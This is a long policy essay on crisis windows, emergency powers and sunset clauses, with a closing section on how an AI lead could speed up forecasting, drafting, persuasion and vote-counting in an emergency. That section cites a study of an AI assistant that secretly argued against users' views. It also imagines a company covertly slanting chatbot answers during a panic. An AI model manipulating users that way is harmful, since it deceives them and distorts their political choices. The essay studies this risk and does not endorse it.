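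On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

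If the bill had been law in June and had replaced the export power, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's findings pointed to an imminent catastrophe, and it would very probably have failed. The court requirement would protect any company from an arbitrary order, but Anthropic had just received one.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and giving the government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

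Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), noting that startups were among the company's most important customers and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

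This reply is persuasive about startups but less so about larger competitors, which might find outside testing and waiting periods harder to bear than Anthropic, which already does much of this work. In the "hoax" post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. That objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because rules strict enough to ruin the leading companies would be unlikely to protect their position.

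Legislators can ask who gains from each clause, whereas guessing at Amodei's motives can't settle the question. But that takes time they may not have in a crisis. Anthropic's unsuccessful bill and its critics' proposals are now available as pre-drafted texts. The leak let opponents find faults in the company's bill while no vote was near, a chance that critics of the PATRIOT Act and the bank bailout never had.

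### The cryptography disclosure of December

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to protect internet traffic. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

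The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies still brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

Officials had begun to act before the announcement. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency saw no immediate threat either.

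The response in those first days consisted of warnings and advice under existing mandates, which required no vote in Congress. There was a good argument for telling the government first, since a public announcement could have sent attackers looking for the same weaknesses before anyone had started to replace the algorithms. But it also meant that only two companies and a few agencies knew of a possible emergency. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply when the news became public. Anyone who had known earlier could have sold in time, or prepared a bill for the policy window the news might open.

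## What the cases share, and what limited the powers afterward

For the three pandemic laws, decision time in this table counts from March 11, 2020.

| Decision | Decision time | Who held the draft | What opponents changed | Expiry date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, 1964 | 6 days | The administration, with a text from that spring | Nothing | None | Repealed in 1971 |
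| Military force authorization, 2001 | 7 days | The White House | Tied it to September 11 | None | In force |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 45 days | The Justice Department, using old proposals | Cut detention powers, dropped others, added sunsets | End of 2005 for 16 provisions | Most powers permanent; three lapsed in 2020 |
| Bank bailout, 2008 | 18 days | The Treasury, using a memo from that spring | Released the money in stages, added court review and overseers | End of 2009, extended to October 2010 | Closed |
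| CARES Act, 2020 | 16 days | Senate Republicans | Raised benefits, added overseers | Varied by programme | Emergency aid over; some permanent changes remain |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 14 days | Officials, using an influenza bill | Added a vote every six months | March 2022 | Most temporary powers gone |
| Hungary's Act XII, 2020 | 19 days | The government | Nothing, but delayed it a week | None | Repealed in June 2020; rule by decree returned and ended in May 2026 |
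| South Korea's martial law, 2024 | No triggering event | The defence minister, copying old decrees | Ended it within about six hours | None | Lifted; the law is now narrower |
| US order on Anthropic's models, 2026 | About 1 day | The Commerce Department, using a 2018 law | Nothing before it took effect | None | Withdrawn after 18 days |

### Patterns and exceptions

Whoever acted first usually had a draft ready, whether a nearly finished bill, as in Britain, or only a memo, as at the Treasury in 2008. The CARES Act fits this pattern least, because its largest programmes were new and only smaller sections came from earlier bills. Having a text ready did not guarantee success. Yoon Suk Yeol had a finished decree and lost the same night, and members of Congress had at least five proposals on AI in 2026, none of which passed.

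Opponents won changes when leaders needed their votes, as in 2001, 2008 and the Senate in March 2020. Hungary's opposition could only delay the bill. The British government was an exception, conceding regular votes despite its large majority, partly because some of its own MPs wanted them. In 1964 members of Congress had enough votes to change the resolution, but they didn't have the administration's evidence, which would have given them a reason to change it.

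An expiry date is a better guide to how long a power lasts than the speed with which the law passed. All four laws that had an expiry date lost at least some of their powers on a set date or at a later renewal. The three laws without one led to years of war or rule by decree. Speed is a poor guide, since the military force authorization took a week and is now 25 years old, while the bailout took 18 days and closed on schedule.

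Nine decisions are too few to prove that end dates were what limited the powers afterward. Legislators find it easier to set end dates for spending powers than for police powers, and easier to get them when the opposition is already strong.

### Crises that produced no law

People mostly remember the crises that ended in a decision, which makes shocks look more powerful than they are. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Obama pressed for new gun laws, and victims' families lobbied senators in person. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would have required background checks for more gun sales. The Yale Daily News reported that polls found 90% of Americans supported such checks.

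The Senate voted on April 17, 2013, four months after the shooting, and the proposal got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains that it had 55 supporters, but the majority leader, Harry Reid, switched his vote so that he could bring it back later. Four Republicans voted for it, while some Democrats from rural states helped block it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013).

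Supporters of gun rights also used the same window to propose making it easier to carry concealed weapons across state lines. MPR News' *Gun control loses* (2013) reports that the Senate rejected this too, along with a ban on high-capacity magazines.

Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013), a commentary written the day after the gun vote, blames the defeat on senators' fear of interest groups that represented about 10% of the public. That is probably part of the answer, but the senators who voted no also faced few immediate consequences. By contrast, the stock market plunged the same day the House rejected the bailout in 2008, and senators who went on blocking the CARES Act would have left their own voters without aid.

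In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Congress passed a narrower gun law about a month later. The two shootings were similar, so the different outcome probably depended more on the proposal and the politics than on the shock.

Major laws also pass without a crisis. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) finds that many kinds of events lead to financial laws, and disputes the common belief that most are hasty responses to a crash.

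### A legislature that can revoke the power

South Korea's National Assembly provided the fastest check, voting to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. Martial law was over by morning. Hungary's parliament could also withdraw its consent at any time, but the governing party held two-thirds of the seats and never did.

The US Congress has a weaker formal position than either. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can take back a power only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Lauenroth (2025) explains in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that Congress therefore usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to revoke a power the president wants to keep. A president can read a vague law broadly, rely on judges to defer on national security, and then protect that reading with the veto. Lauenroth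 quotes the law professor Neal Katyal, who calls this a "ratchet-and-lock scheme".

US presidents can also keep a declared emergency going for decades by renewing it every year. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, cites a count of 25 emergencies that had lasted ten years or longer. The oldest began in 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. In December 2024 committees in both chambers approved a bill under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it, and only one member voted against the bill. By May 2026 nobody had reintroduced it in the new Congress.

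Few countries have all the rules that helped in Seoul. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that by 2017, 56% of constitutions with emergency provisions required a second body to approve the declaration. About 36% of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and let the legislature decide on extensions. Only 15% of the emergency provisions banned dissolving the legislature during an emergency, a ban that Germany lacked in the early 1930s.

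### Courts

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon 111 days after his impeachment, when martial law had been over for four months. American courts took years. Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* describes a cycle in which judges stay quiet at the height of an emergency and reassert themselves when the fear fades.

After September 11 the Supreme Court did not decide a case on the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* it accepted that the military force authorization allowed the government to detain suspected enemy fighters, but said they must have a chance to contest the evidence. In 2006 it ruled against the military commissions the Bush administration had set up to try detainees. In 2008 it let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention in court. Posner and Vermeule point out that even in the last two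 cases the Court required only more legal process and did not order anyone's release.

A government can also end a case before judges rule on it. Hungary's government let decrees expire and issued new ones, and the Commerce Department withdrew its order on Anthropic's models while a lawsuit was pending. Even a defeat in court may do little to constrain a president. Donald Trump's global tariffs took effect at once. The Supreme Court later ruled that he could not use emergency economic powers to impose them, but it left the underlying declaration of emergency untouched, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation notes.

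### Oversight bodies

The oversight bodies set up in 2008 and 2020 mainly supplied information. None could stop a payment, and some took months to start work. According to the Cato Institute's *Leashing the Surveillance State*, government auditors found widespread misuse of national security letters, and federal courts held parts of the law on them unconstitutional. The FBI can still issue these letters.

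Such findings had more effect when Congress already had to vote. By 2015, according to an opinion piece published by Common Dreams (2015), both the federal oversight board and a review group appointed by the president had found no evidence that bulk collection of phone records played a pivotal role in any investigation. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act was about to expire, so opponents could use both findings in a debate that supporters could not avoid. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credits the expiry date with opening that debate.

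### Elections

Elections took a long time to limit emergency powers, but they changed the most. Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán six years after the first pandemic decree, but the new parliament had to turn many of his measures into ordinary law. The new government also extended the separate emergency over migration that it had inherited.

An election can also serve as a check if it comes before the crisis. The vote of April 2024 gave South Korea's opposition the majority that ended martial law eight months later. The American election of November 1964 did not check Johnson, who won by a landslide three months after the Tonkin resolution, when voters did not know that the second attack had never happened.

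### Sunset clauses: review or routine

Sunset clauses ended the bailout and most of Britain's temporary pandemic powers after about two years, but the expanded power in section 215 lasted more than 18 years. Legal scholars disagree about whether such a clause makes legislators reconsider a law or merely helps a bad law pass.

Lauenroth defends expiry dates because they let Congress end a power by doing nothing, which leaves the president nothing to veto. The main example is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad. After revelations that FBI staff had misused it, Congress renewed it for only four months in December 2023. In April 2024 Congress renewed it for two more years, early in the morning after it had expired. Members at least had to argue about section 702, whereas they could ignore the military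 force authorization for years.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses make matters worse, because legislators who worry about civil liberties accept a law as temporary and the promised review then does not correct it. In Berman's account, supporters of sunsets expect the fear to have passed by the expiry date, and they underestimate the president's influence over counterterrorism policy. On this view, the sunsets, which were the critics' main victory in 2001, helped to pass the powers that the critics opposed.

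British experience partly supports Berman. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that when the House of Lords debated in 2003 whether to renew the indefinite detention of foreign terrorist suspects, only four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. A House of Commons committee later spent 32 minutes considering a five-year renewal of another set of restrictions on terrorist suspects. Members complained that they had not been told how the powers were working.

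In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016), Blackbourn and McGarrity expected little from the coming expiry of the Australian intelligence service's questioning and detention powers, because earlier reviews had achieved little. Sunset clauses in ordinary legislation have the same problem. American states began putting expiry dates on their agencies in 1976, and Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews removed the weakest agencies and the rest then learned how to survive.

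By contrast, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most temporary laws passed by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had expired. Their share of all new laws had grown from about 3% in the first Knesset to 15% in the nineteenth. The study covered temporary laws of every kind, so it does not show that security powers expire as often as other temporary laws.

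Two sets of experiments tested the psychology behind this dispute. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked Israelis whether interrogators should be allowed to use physical force on Jewish Israeli terrorism suspects. In the first experiment, 1,206 people read different versions of the proposal. When the policy was described as new, 59.2% approved it. When it was described as already in force, 74.8% approved keeping it, and whether it had been in force for six months or five years made no significant difference.

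The word "temporary" had a weaker effect. When people saw only one version of a new policy, it was about equally popular whether it was permanent or had a time limit. In the third experiment, 395 people saw all the choices side by side. About 44% chose a temporary policy, 17.5% chose a permanent one, and 39% rejected the policy.

Those who wanted a time limit mostly picked the shortest one offered. One year was chosen by 12.6% when six months was also available, but by 32.5% when one year was the minimum. The side that sets the options in a negotiation over a sunset clause can therefore influence the outcome. In 2001, for example, the House committee's two-year limit was no longer an option when the leaders of Congress settled on four years.

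The participants were members of the public considering one policy in one country. They may also have assumed that a policy up for renewal had worked. Legislators have staff and party leaders, and sometimes know more.

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, ran a similar test with 1,639 American adults, who read about laws on drug overdoses or on the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those on low incomes. Adding a sunset clause did not raise overall support. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. These results are evidence against the claim that a sunset clause makes any law easier to pass, but they fit a narrower version of Berman's argument, in which the clause wins over particular opponents whose votes matter.

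Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) conclude that a sunset clause needs precise wording and a substantive review to be useful. The all-or-nothing votes on Britain's Coronavirus Act fell short of a substantive review, as did the renewals of section 215 while the government's interpretation of it was secret.

### How often emergencies damage democracy

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% under a state of emergency.

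An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%. Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends noticeably on how the researchers did the analysis.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts or the press has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an uprising can damage democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency. The 2019 version acknowledges this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Yoon's declaration was partly a symptom, since he and the opposition had been in conflict for months.

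In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found that in established democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies declared over man-made events inside the country were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. If emergency powers alone caused this decline, some of it should also follow natural disasters. The result therefore suggests that political conflict explains much of the link, although disaster emergencies may also be shorter and give the government fewer powers. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the highest court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

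*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution.

They also found, surprisingly, that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This may be because an extra requirement gives an impatient government one more rule to break, or because countries with a history of abuse adopted stricter rules. Either way, requiring another approval does not guarantee against misuse.

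Legality is an imperfect measure of harm. South Korea's declaration was unlawful but lasted about six hours, while Orbán's government ruled by decree for most of six years and could usually cite rules that its own majority had written.

### The ratchet effect and its critics

The American economist Robert Higgs made the best-known case for the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which traced the growth of the US government through the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis, spending and controls shrank but stayed above the level the earlier trend would have produced. Some powers also survived unused until a later president needed them. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy, which Congress had passed for the First World War.

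Critics reply that government also grew without crises. Congress created the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, during an economic boom, and governments in other rich countries expanded as their citizens became richer and older. Someone who studies only crises will tend to credit them with growth that would have happened anyway. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, have also questioned whether a ratchet applies to civil liberties, which broadened in the United States over the twentieth century despite its wars. The internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War is now widely regarded as a disgrace rather than a model to follow.

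The cases support a weaker claim than Higgs's. Most crises had some lasting effect, but often not through the power people had argued about. The bailout ended, but the higher limit on deposit insurance became permanent. Britain's emergency powers mostly expired, but video hearings stayed. Hungary repealed Act XII and copied its central power into another law the same day. Checking only whether the original measure has expired will therefore miss much of the ratchet effect.

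### Posner and Vermeule against Ackerman

Posner and Vermeule argue that the executive will inevitably take charge in a serious crisis, and that courts should defer to it on security. In a 2009 article, they compare the aftermath of September 11 with the financial crash. In both, a visible disaster revealed a threat that few people understood, and even the experts disagreed about what to do. Legislators were aware of how little they understood, and the public wanted action. They write that rational legislators in that position can only "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best".

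Posner and Vermeule draw on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt argued that legislatures and courts "come too late" in a modern state, because they make and apply general rules while events keep changing. Posner and Vermeule think politics restrains a president more than law does. George W. Bush claimed broad powers of his own in 2001, when he was popular, but deferred to Congress in 2008, when he was unpopular.

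They accept that Congress pushed back in both crises. The PATRIOT Act was a substantial compromise compared with what the administration had asked for, but it was also a large grant of new power compared with the law before the attacks. Some of the dispute about whether Congress resisted is about which comparison to use.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, agrees that a government must be able to act at once after a terrorist attack, if only to reassure the public. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes rules to keep the emergency short. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or two at most if it was not. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it further would take 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on.

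After about seven months, just over a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency. Ackerman expects the rule to affect everyone's behaviour much sooner. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. The governing party would find it harder to campaign as the country's only defender. A legislator could vote for the emergency twice, earn a reputation for being tough on terrorism, and then oppose another extension.

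Civil libertarians also criticized Ackerman's proposal. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected to letting the government detain people without evidence, even briefly. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, rejected a separate set of constitutional rules for emergencies.

Posner and Vermeule's account fits the first days of most of these crises. Congress passed two broad war authorizations within days, the courts ruled years later, and the Commerce Department claimed a power that few people had thought it had. South Korea is the clearest exception. Legislatures can more often act in time to stop a response than to design one, and South Korea's legislators only had to decide whether martial law should end. They needed no expert knowledge for that decision, and they acted before the president could make much use of martial law.

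The Tonkin resolution is a stronger objection to deference. The case for trusting the executive depends on the executive having better information. It did in 1964, but Congress still received a false report. Political limits also failed, because voters and legislators could not punish a mistake they did not know about.

The bailout fits Posner and Vermeule better, but without Schmitt's darker implications. In his history of the crash, discussed in The New Rambler's *Review of To the Edge*, Philip Wallach agrees that officials improvised their powers and thought about legitimacy later. No leader emerged in 2008 who claimed to speak for the whole people, but in Hungary, where the same party controlled the government and the legislature, a leader largely did.

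Ackerman's rule would have had mixed results. In December 2005 the House voted 251 to 174 to renew the PATRIOT Act, a 59% majority that falls short of even the rule's 60% stage. Motsenok and colleagues also tentatively suggest requiring a larger majority for extensions, because people find it so easy to continue an existing policy.

The rule might have done less in Britain. MPs renewed the Coronavirus Act in September 2020 and March 2021 with 93% and 86% of the votes cast, enough to pass even the 80% stage. But many MPs did not vote, and the votes in favour came to 51% and 74% of all 650 members. Both renewals would have failed if the rule had counted every member. Anyone who adopted the rule would have to decide in advance whether to count votes cast or all members.

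Ackerman designed the rule for terrorism, and it would have been risky in a financial panic. In January 2009 only 52 senators, about 55% of those voting, voted to allow the release of the second half of the bailout money. A rule that let a minority stop the money could have frightened the investors the programme was meant to calm.

Hungary's case shows two loopholes in the rule. Orbán's allies cast 137 votes for Act XII, 69% of all members, which would have been just short of the 70% required by the summer of 2020. But the government ended the emergency in June and declared new ones in November and the following February. Each declaration would have restarted the count, unless the rule treated a repeated emergency as a continuation of the first. Orbán's allies also had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so they could have abolished the rule.

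The rule would also apply only to declared emergencies. The PATRIOT Act changed ordinary law, and the Commerce Department declared no emergency before it wrote to Anthropic.

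## How an AI lead could help someone exploit or anticipate a window

Most crisis decisions go through five steps. Someone sees the shock coming, has a draft ready, wins over a few key people, gets the votes and carries out the decision. Better AI would help much more with some steps than with others. The evidence is also uneven, because researchers have run large tests of forecasting and persuasion but few, if any, of emergency lawmaking.

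### Seeing it coming

Until recently, AI was clearly worse at forecasting than skilled people. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of AI bots by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead over the ten best bots had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, too little to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

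Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, have lost most of their lead as well. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. A weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since.

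*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the answers to many of these questions are easy to look up, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little past data. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to make this objection, but it applies to crises, which are also new situations with little past data.

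Good Judgment had stronger numbers a few months earlier. In its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, and the best AI scored 0.059, about 50% higher. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. The July results have superseded this comparison.

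Someone planning for a policy window also needs conditional forecasts, such as how far shares will fall if the House rejects a bailout, and how many members will then change their votes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he asked thought it was still worse than the best people.

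AI is hard for both kinds of forecaster to predict. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. It solved one in September. Someone waiting for an AI crisis would therefore get less help from forecasts than someone waiting for a bank failure.

A good forecaster might say that a bank has a 10% chance of failing this year, which is enough reason to draft a plan but doesn't show when it will be needed. AI helps mainly because it can watch many more risks. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas an AI system could check hundreds of possible shocks every morning. But sometimes foresight can't be used until the shock arrives. US Treasury officials saw the need for a bank rescue in the spring of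 2008, and their "Break the Glass" memo stayed in reserve for five months.

### Having a text

Writing speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters before a councillor revealed that ChatGPT had written it. A national emergency law is harder to draft, because it has to fit into dozens of existing statutes, and a wrong cross-reference can accidentally grant or cancel a power. There seems to be no public test that compares AI with experienced legislative lawyers at drafting the same emergency bill under a deadline, with independent experts checking for mistakes.

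Past crises suggest that faster drafting would save little time. The Justice Department took about a week to draft its text in 2001, the Treasury a few days in 2008, and the German government less than a day in 1933.

An AI lead would probably matter more before a crisis than during it. British officials had prepared for an influenza pandemic, so their bill suited a wave of staff sickness better than a long lockdown. An actor with an AI lead could keep draft bills for 50 emergencies, update them whenever the law changed, and adapt the closest one overnight.

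AI could also word laws more cleverly. The definition of "troubled assets" in the bailout law let the Treasury buy bank shares, although most people expected it to buy mortgage securities. AI could search for similar definitions that look narrow during debate but later prove broad.

### Winning over key people

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes.

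AI moved them by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. Professional canvassers managed 6.9 points and ordinary people 4.7. The debaters still lost after training against the AI.

The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as theirs. The AI normally sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

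In a crisis, leaders settle most deals by phone or in person. The AI's advantage came from sending more text than a person could type, so it would lose much of that advantage in a spoken conversation. An aide could still give a negotiator arguments from an AI system during the talks, but these experiments did not test that.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Fading is a serious problem for someone who wants to change a country's opinions. It matters much less in a crisis, because the vote may be only days away and any law passed remains after the effect has faded.

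Not every study finds an advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested how well a chatbot could persuade 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. It used a model from early 2025, and later models may be more persuasive.

Getting people to listen is a bigger problem than finding the right argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. Over eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage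 point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the assistant. By the end, 60% had seen a mention.

A crisis might remove this obstacle. During a banking panic, millions of people would ask their chatbots about the bailout on their own, so a company that had secretly slanted the answers would reach far more people. They would also hear about the bailout from other sources, which might weaken the effect of the slanted answers.

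All of these experiments used members of the public, most of them paid to take part. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI can persuade a legislator, or a legislator's closest adviser, during an emergency. Legislators have staff who check claims, party leaders who can punish them and voters who will remember how they voted. They also have much less time to talk to an AI than a paid participant does.

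### Getting the votes and carrying out the decision

Someone with an AI lead might do better by persuading voters to contact their representatives. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, in which AI tried to get participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

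The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not get the most petition signatures. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. An actor in a hurry could therefore skip trying to change minds and focus on finding sympathisers and getting them to act. Angry calls from voters helped to defeat the first bailout bill in 2008, and AI could have organised such calls for either side. But phoning a congressional office takes more effort than signing a petition, and these participants too were paid to talk to the AI.

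Counting votes is a forecasting problem, and an AI lead could help a lot with it. Each member of Congress has a long public record of votes, speeches and donors. If a system could predict which concession would win over which member, leaders could concede only what they had to. Nobody seems to have measured how well AI predicts this when members are frightened and their party is divided, as in September 2008.

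AI could make the biggest difference after the vote. The Treasury gave up its plan to buy mortgage securities partly because valuing so many different kinds would have taken too long. Strong AI could have valued them much faster, and the Treasury might then have carried out the plan that Congress thought it was approving. The same ability would help a government carry out a bad decision before anyone could stop it.

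### An illustration: the bailout's 15 days with AI

The table covers the 15 days from the request to congressional leaders on September 18, 2008, to the signing of the law on October 3. It lists each day under the activity that most held up the decision, although staff often did several things at once. The last two columns are rough guesses about a hypothetical case.

| Activity | Days in 2008 | Days if only the Treasury had strong AI | Days if Congress had it too |
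|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting: the first text (September 18 to 20) and writing up the deal (September 27 to 28) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading and questioning: the hearings (September 23 and 24) and the last day before the first vote | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bargaining: the rest of the week before the deal, and the two days after the failed vote | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Voting: from the Senate vote on October 1 to the House vote on October 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
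| Total | 15 | 13 | 11 |

If the Treasury alone had strong AI, the process might be only two days shorter, because members of Congress would still need time to read the text and consult one another. Bargaining might even take longer, since members would have good reason to distrust every clause if they knew that a much stronger AI than their own had written the bill.

If only one side had an AI lead, it would change the bill's content more than its schedule. The Treasury could have tested every proposed amendment overnight and objected only to those that would restrict it. Congressional staff with their own AI could have listed everything the bill would let the Treasury buy. The list would have included bank shares, so members could have argued about the terms before the vote. The AI might also have shown them that demanding warrants from every bank would spoil the planned auctions.

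A more accurate forecast of the vote might have saved more time than faster writing. After the House rejected the bill, Congress took four more days to pass a new version. Leaders who had foreseen the defeat could have added the tax breaks and the higher deposit guarantee beforehand. But the fall in share prices after the defeat may have changed some votes, so it's hard to say whether these additions would have been enough to pass the bill without it.

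### Rozenshtein's argument that AI favours the executive

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who later analysed the government's order on Anthropic's models, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI will shift power from Congress and the courts to the president. He describes five ways this could happen, starting with emergency powers.

In his account, the main limit on emergency powers has been that emergencies are rare and come to an end. AI weakens this limit because it lets foreign attackers find and exploit weaknesses in power grids, banks and water systems on a previously impossible scale. The threat then never quite goes away, so governments always have a justification for special powers.

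He imagines an AI-assisted attack on American infrastructure. Within hours the president invokes several standing emergency powers, and AI systems begin monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place, ready for the next emergency. Congress reacts too slowly to prevent this, secrecy hides the details, and judges defer to the president on national security. The president's own AI systems might also assess the threat, and so help decide what counts as an emergency.

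The other four ways make the first more powerful:

- Automated enforcement would let a president apply every law to everyone, where officials now have to choose their cases.
- The government could flood the public with messages tailored to each person.
- Secret military and intelligence systems could act within seconds, for reasons that even their operators could not explain.
- AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could check the work of nearly three million federal employees against the president's wishes.

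The last of these is the most directly relevant to carrying out a decision. Officials who delay, object to or misunderstand orders have always limited what a president can do. Rozenshtein argues that this friction may protect people from tyranny. He also cites Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse video, where 20 people can do work that once took 2,000.

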